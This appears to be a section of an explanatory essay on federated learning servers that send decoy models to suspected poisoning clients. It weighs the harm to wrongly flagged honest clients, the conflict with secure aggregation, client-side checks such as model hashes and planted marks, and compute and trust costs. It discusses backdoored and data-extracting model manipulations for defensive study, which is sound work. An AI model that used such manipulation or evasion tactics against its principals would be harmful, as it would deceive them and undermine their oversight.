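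When the server wrongly excludes an honest client, the other participants lose the benefit of its data. Masse and colleagues object to removing flagged clients because detector mistakes then reduce the number of participants, but their approach has the same drawback if the server leaves flagged clients' updates out of the genuine model. In the SafeFL study's CIFAR-10 tests without an attack, accuracy was 72% with FLAME and 84% with SafeFL, compared with 85% for plain averaging. Wrongly excluded clients may explain part of FLAME's lower accuracy, but probably not all of it, since another detector that flagged nobody reached only 75%. On MNIST, FLDetector flagged 48% of honest clients and accuracy was still 96%. But accuracy can fall sharply for a minority while the average barely changes, as might happen for children if the server excluded children's hospitals.

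Sending an honest client a decoy by mistake may also make that client look more suspicious. In the second round of the earlier example, an honest client with the genuine model sends +0.08, while one with the decoy would send about +0.28. If the server compares these updates directly, the deceived client looks like an outlier because its update is three and a half times as large as the others. The server can avoid this by judging each update against the model that the client received. This too is reasoning, not an experimental result.

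### Would removal be fairer?

If the server openly removes an honest client, the client's owner knows that something is wrong and can check the equipment, ask the server's operator to review the decision, keep using an older model or join another project. The owner of a deceived client has no reason to do any of these things, and the client keeps using its computing power to train a model that nobody else will use.

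Whether an honest client can realistically appeal its removal depends on the system. Twenty hospitals working together probably have contacts at the organisation that runs the server, so they could appeal. A phone's owner may not know that the phone takes part in federated learning. For that owner, the main advantage of removal is that the phone stops receiving new models, including counterfeit ones.

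Silent exclusion also gives the client no notice, but it is the safest of the three responses when the server is unsure, because the client keeps the genuine model. In the SafeFL study, the server does this by ignoring a suspect's model for the current round only. The paper explains that attackers may behave well in some rounds and that permanent removal could exclude honest clients.

### How could the server limit the harm?

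The server could wait for several flags before it sends a decoy, and silently exclude suspicious updates in the meantime. In the example with 1,000 clients, if the server requires flags in three consecutive rounds and errors are independent, it will deceive about 43 malicious clients and, on average, 0.1 honest ones. But if the detector makes most of its mistakes on the same 40 honest clients because their data are unusual, it will flag them every time. The server will then deceive those 40 along with the 43 malicious clients, so waiting will hardly have helped.

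Fixing repeated errors requires different evidence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give the server a few clients known to be honest. The server reduces each update to two numbers that capture the largest differences between clients, then looks for dense clusters, using the distance between two known honest clients to decide what counts as close. At first it also keeps isolated updates. A generator then produces artificial points near the edge of the honest cluster, and the server groups all the points again. The artificial points can connect an unusual honest update to the main cluster, while more distant updates remain outside. This method is meant to recover honest updates for training, but a deceptive server could use this second grouping as a check before sending a decoy. An attacker whose updates stay near the edge of the honest cluster might also pass.

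Periodic re-testing could help clients that the server has already deceived. For example, the server could send them the genuine model again and check whether their updates look normal. But an attacker would notice the sudden change from the decoy, and one that alternates between honest and malicious behaviour might pass the test.

The server could instead use the decoy as the test. An honest client trains on its own data, so it should tend to repair the damage in the decoy. In the two-round example, an honest client would push the decoy's parameter back up, whereas the attacker's clients pushed it further down. If a client repeatedly repairs the decoy, the server could return that client to the genuine model. An attacker who knew this rule could have its clients train honestly until the server returned them to the genuine model, but they would have to stop attacking in the meantime.

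The operator could also limit how wrong a decoy may be, for example by requiring its accuracy on ordinary data to stay within two percentage points of the genuine model's. That would protect honest clients from a ruined model but not from a hidden backdoor, and it would show an attacker who wanted to ruin the model that the attack had failed. For high-stakes uses, a better rule is that clients may receive decoys during training, but the server sends everyone the genuine final model and no client uses an intermediate model for real decisions. The attacker would eventually get the genuine model too, as under silent exclusion.

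### Why does deception conflict with secure aggregation?

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that a deceptive server needs in order to find suspects. One compromise is to let the server see only the combined update of each small group. Suppose the server divides the 1,000 clients at random into groups of ten. About 40% of the groups will contain at least one of the 50 attackers. Even if the server identified these groups perfectly and sent decoys to every member, it would deceive 37% of honest clients, and seven in eight of the clients it deceived would be honest.

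Clients could instead add random noise to their updates, which leaves the updates visible but reveals less about the data. The SafeFL study reports that its detector still protected the model's accuracy when clients did this. But even without an attack, the highest noise level mentioned lowered the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 from 85% to 70%.

Deception also requires the server to send different models to different clients, and dishonest servers do the same to extract private data. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reviews attacks in which the server alters the model for chosen clients so that their updates reveal more. Some of these attacks try to bypass secure aggregation. For instance, the server could send nine of ten clients a model in which one layer cannot learn. Their updates for that layer would be zero, so the combined update for it would be the tenth client's alone.

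Clients can prevent this by making secure aggregation work only when everyone has the same model. In the example from the first section, two clients with updates of 0.1 and 0.3 hid them with a shared secret number, 7.4. Suppose each client now calculates the secret number partly from the model it received. If the second client has a decoy, it might get 2.9 instead. The server would then receive 7.5 and −2.6, which add up to 4.9 instead of 0.4. This protects honest clients from a dishonest server, but clients with decoys and clients with the genuine model can no longer be included in the same sum.

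### Which checks would expose a decoy?

Wang and Li propose a check that a client can run before normal training. The client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples and records the average, spread and largest absolute value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually alter. For one kind of layer, it records the outputs instead. After each step, it calculates how many standard deviations the new values lie from the earlier ones. The largest result stayed below 4,000 for an ordinary model but reached almost 100 billion under one data-stealing attack. The check took less than a second on a powerful desktop computer. If the result is suspicious, the client can sit out the round.

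*Poison to Detect* (2025) considers a server that sends a client a model fitted too closely to that client's own data, for instance by combining the updates of only a few clients. To detect this, the client plants a mark in its update, such as a few deliberately mislabelled examples, and checks how strongly the mark appears in the next global model. The table lists these and other checks. Its last column is inferred, because the tests covered dishonest servers, not decoys.

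| What the client checks | What it can reveal about a dishonest server | Would it expose a decoy? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's structure | An added layer that copies private data | No, if the decoy has the normal structure |
| The first image filters | Filters that pass images through almost unchanged | Probably not |
| Changes during five training steps | Parameters altered to extract data | Perhaps, if the decoy's parameters fit together badly |
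| Errors on the client's own data | A model designed for something other than the task | Yes, if the decoy is ruined; probably not if it only has a backdoor |
| The strength of the client's own mark | A model built from too few clients' updates | Yes, if the decoy comes mainly from suspects' updates |
| Whether other clients have the same model | Any difference between clients | Yes |

The last check is the simplest and the hardest for a deceptive server to defeat. Clients could publish a hash of the model they received, and a single mismatch would reveal that the server had sent them different models. An attacker with several clients could compare their models privately, but public hashes would let even an attacker with one client discover a decoy. The other checks have the same drawback, because an attacker can also use them to recognise a false model.

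Honest clients can also get into trouble by checking whether the server is deceiving them. *Poison to Detect* warns that planting a mark is a mild form of poisoning, so a server with robust aggregation may flag the client. If that server also used decoys, it might then send the client the kind of counterfeit model the client was checking for. The test can also raise false alarms about an honest server. A client with unique data may find its mark unusually strong because no other client has similar data to counterbalance it. *Poison to Detect* suggests hiding future marks within the normal variation of honest updates to make them less likely to trigger the server's detector.

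### Who pays for the extra computation?

The server needs a detector before it can use decoys. On FashionMNIST, Sameera K. M. and colleagues measured times of 0.02 seconds for the median, 0.36 for their own method, 0.71 for Krum and 1.86 for FLAME. These times are short compared with training, although larger models would take longer. SafeFL requires a larger one-off computation. To make its 100 artificial test images for CIFAR-10, the server repeats a cycle of 15 training steps 5,000 times. It also needs up to 22.4 gigabytes of extra storage, depending on the dataset. Building and testing decoys adds to the server's work.

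Honest clients may waste more computation than the attacker. In the example with 1,000 clients, about 48 honest clients train on the decoy in every round in which they all take part. The attacker may calculate one update and send it from all 48 of its flagged clients. If that calculation takes as much work as one honest client's training, honest clients waste about 48 times as much computation as the attacker. A test that measured only the attacker's wasted computation would not show this.

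### Can clients trust a server that may lie?

Once clients know that the server uses decoys, a bad result becomes harder to interpret. In the example, an honest client has a 5% chance of receiving a decoy. Suppose decoys perform badly on a client's data 90% of the time and the genuine model 10% of the time. A client that gets a bad result then has about a 32% chance of holding a decoy. Most of these clients have the genuine model, but they can't easily confirm it, and some may sit out rounds or leave. Clients with unusual data have the most reason to leave, because the genuine model often works badly for them and detectors flag them more often.

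If the operator kept the policy secret, participants would not have these doubts until someone discovered it, but they would then have reason to question every model they had received. Announcing the policy would be more honest and might slow cautious attackers. The operator could also promise never to use decoys in the final model, let an independent auditor see which clients received them, and publish hashes of all the genuine models after training. Each client could then check whether it had been deceived. The attacker could too, but only after it was too late to use the information in that training run.

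The announcement would also give a dishonest server an excuse. In an ordinary federated system, a client that discovers it has received a different model from everyone else has strong evidence of misconduct. If clients have agreed to decoys, a server caught altering models to extract private data could say it was only deceiving a suspected attacker. An auditor could check that claim, but the clients would have to trust the auditor.
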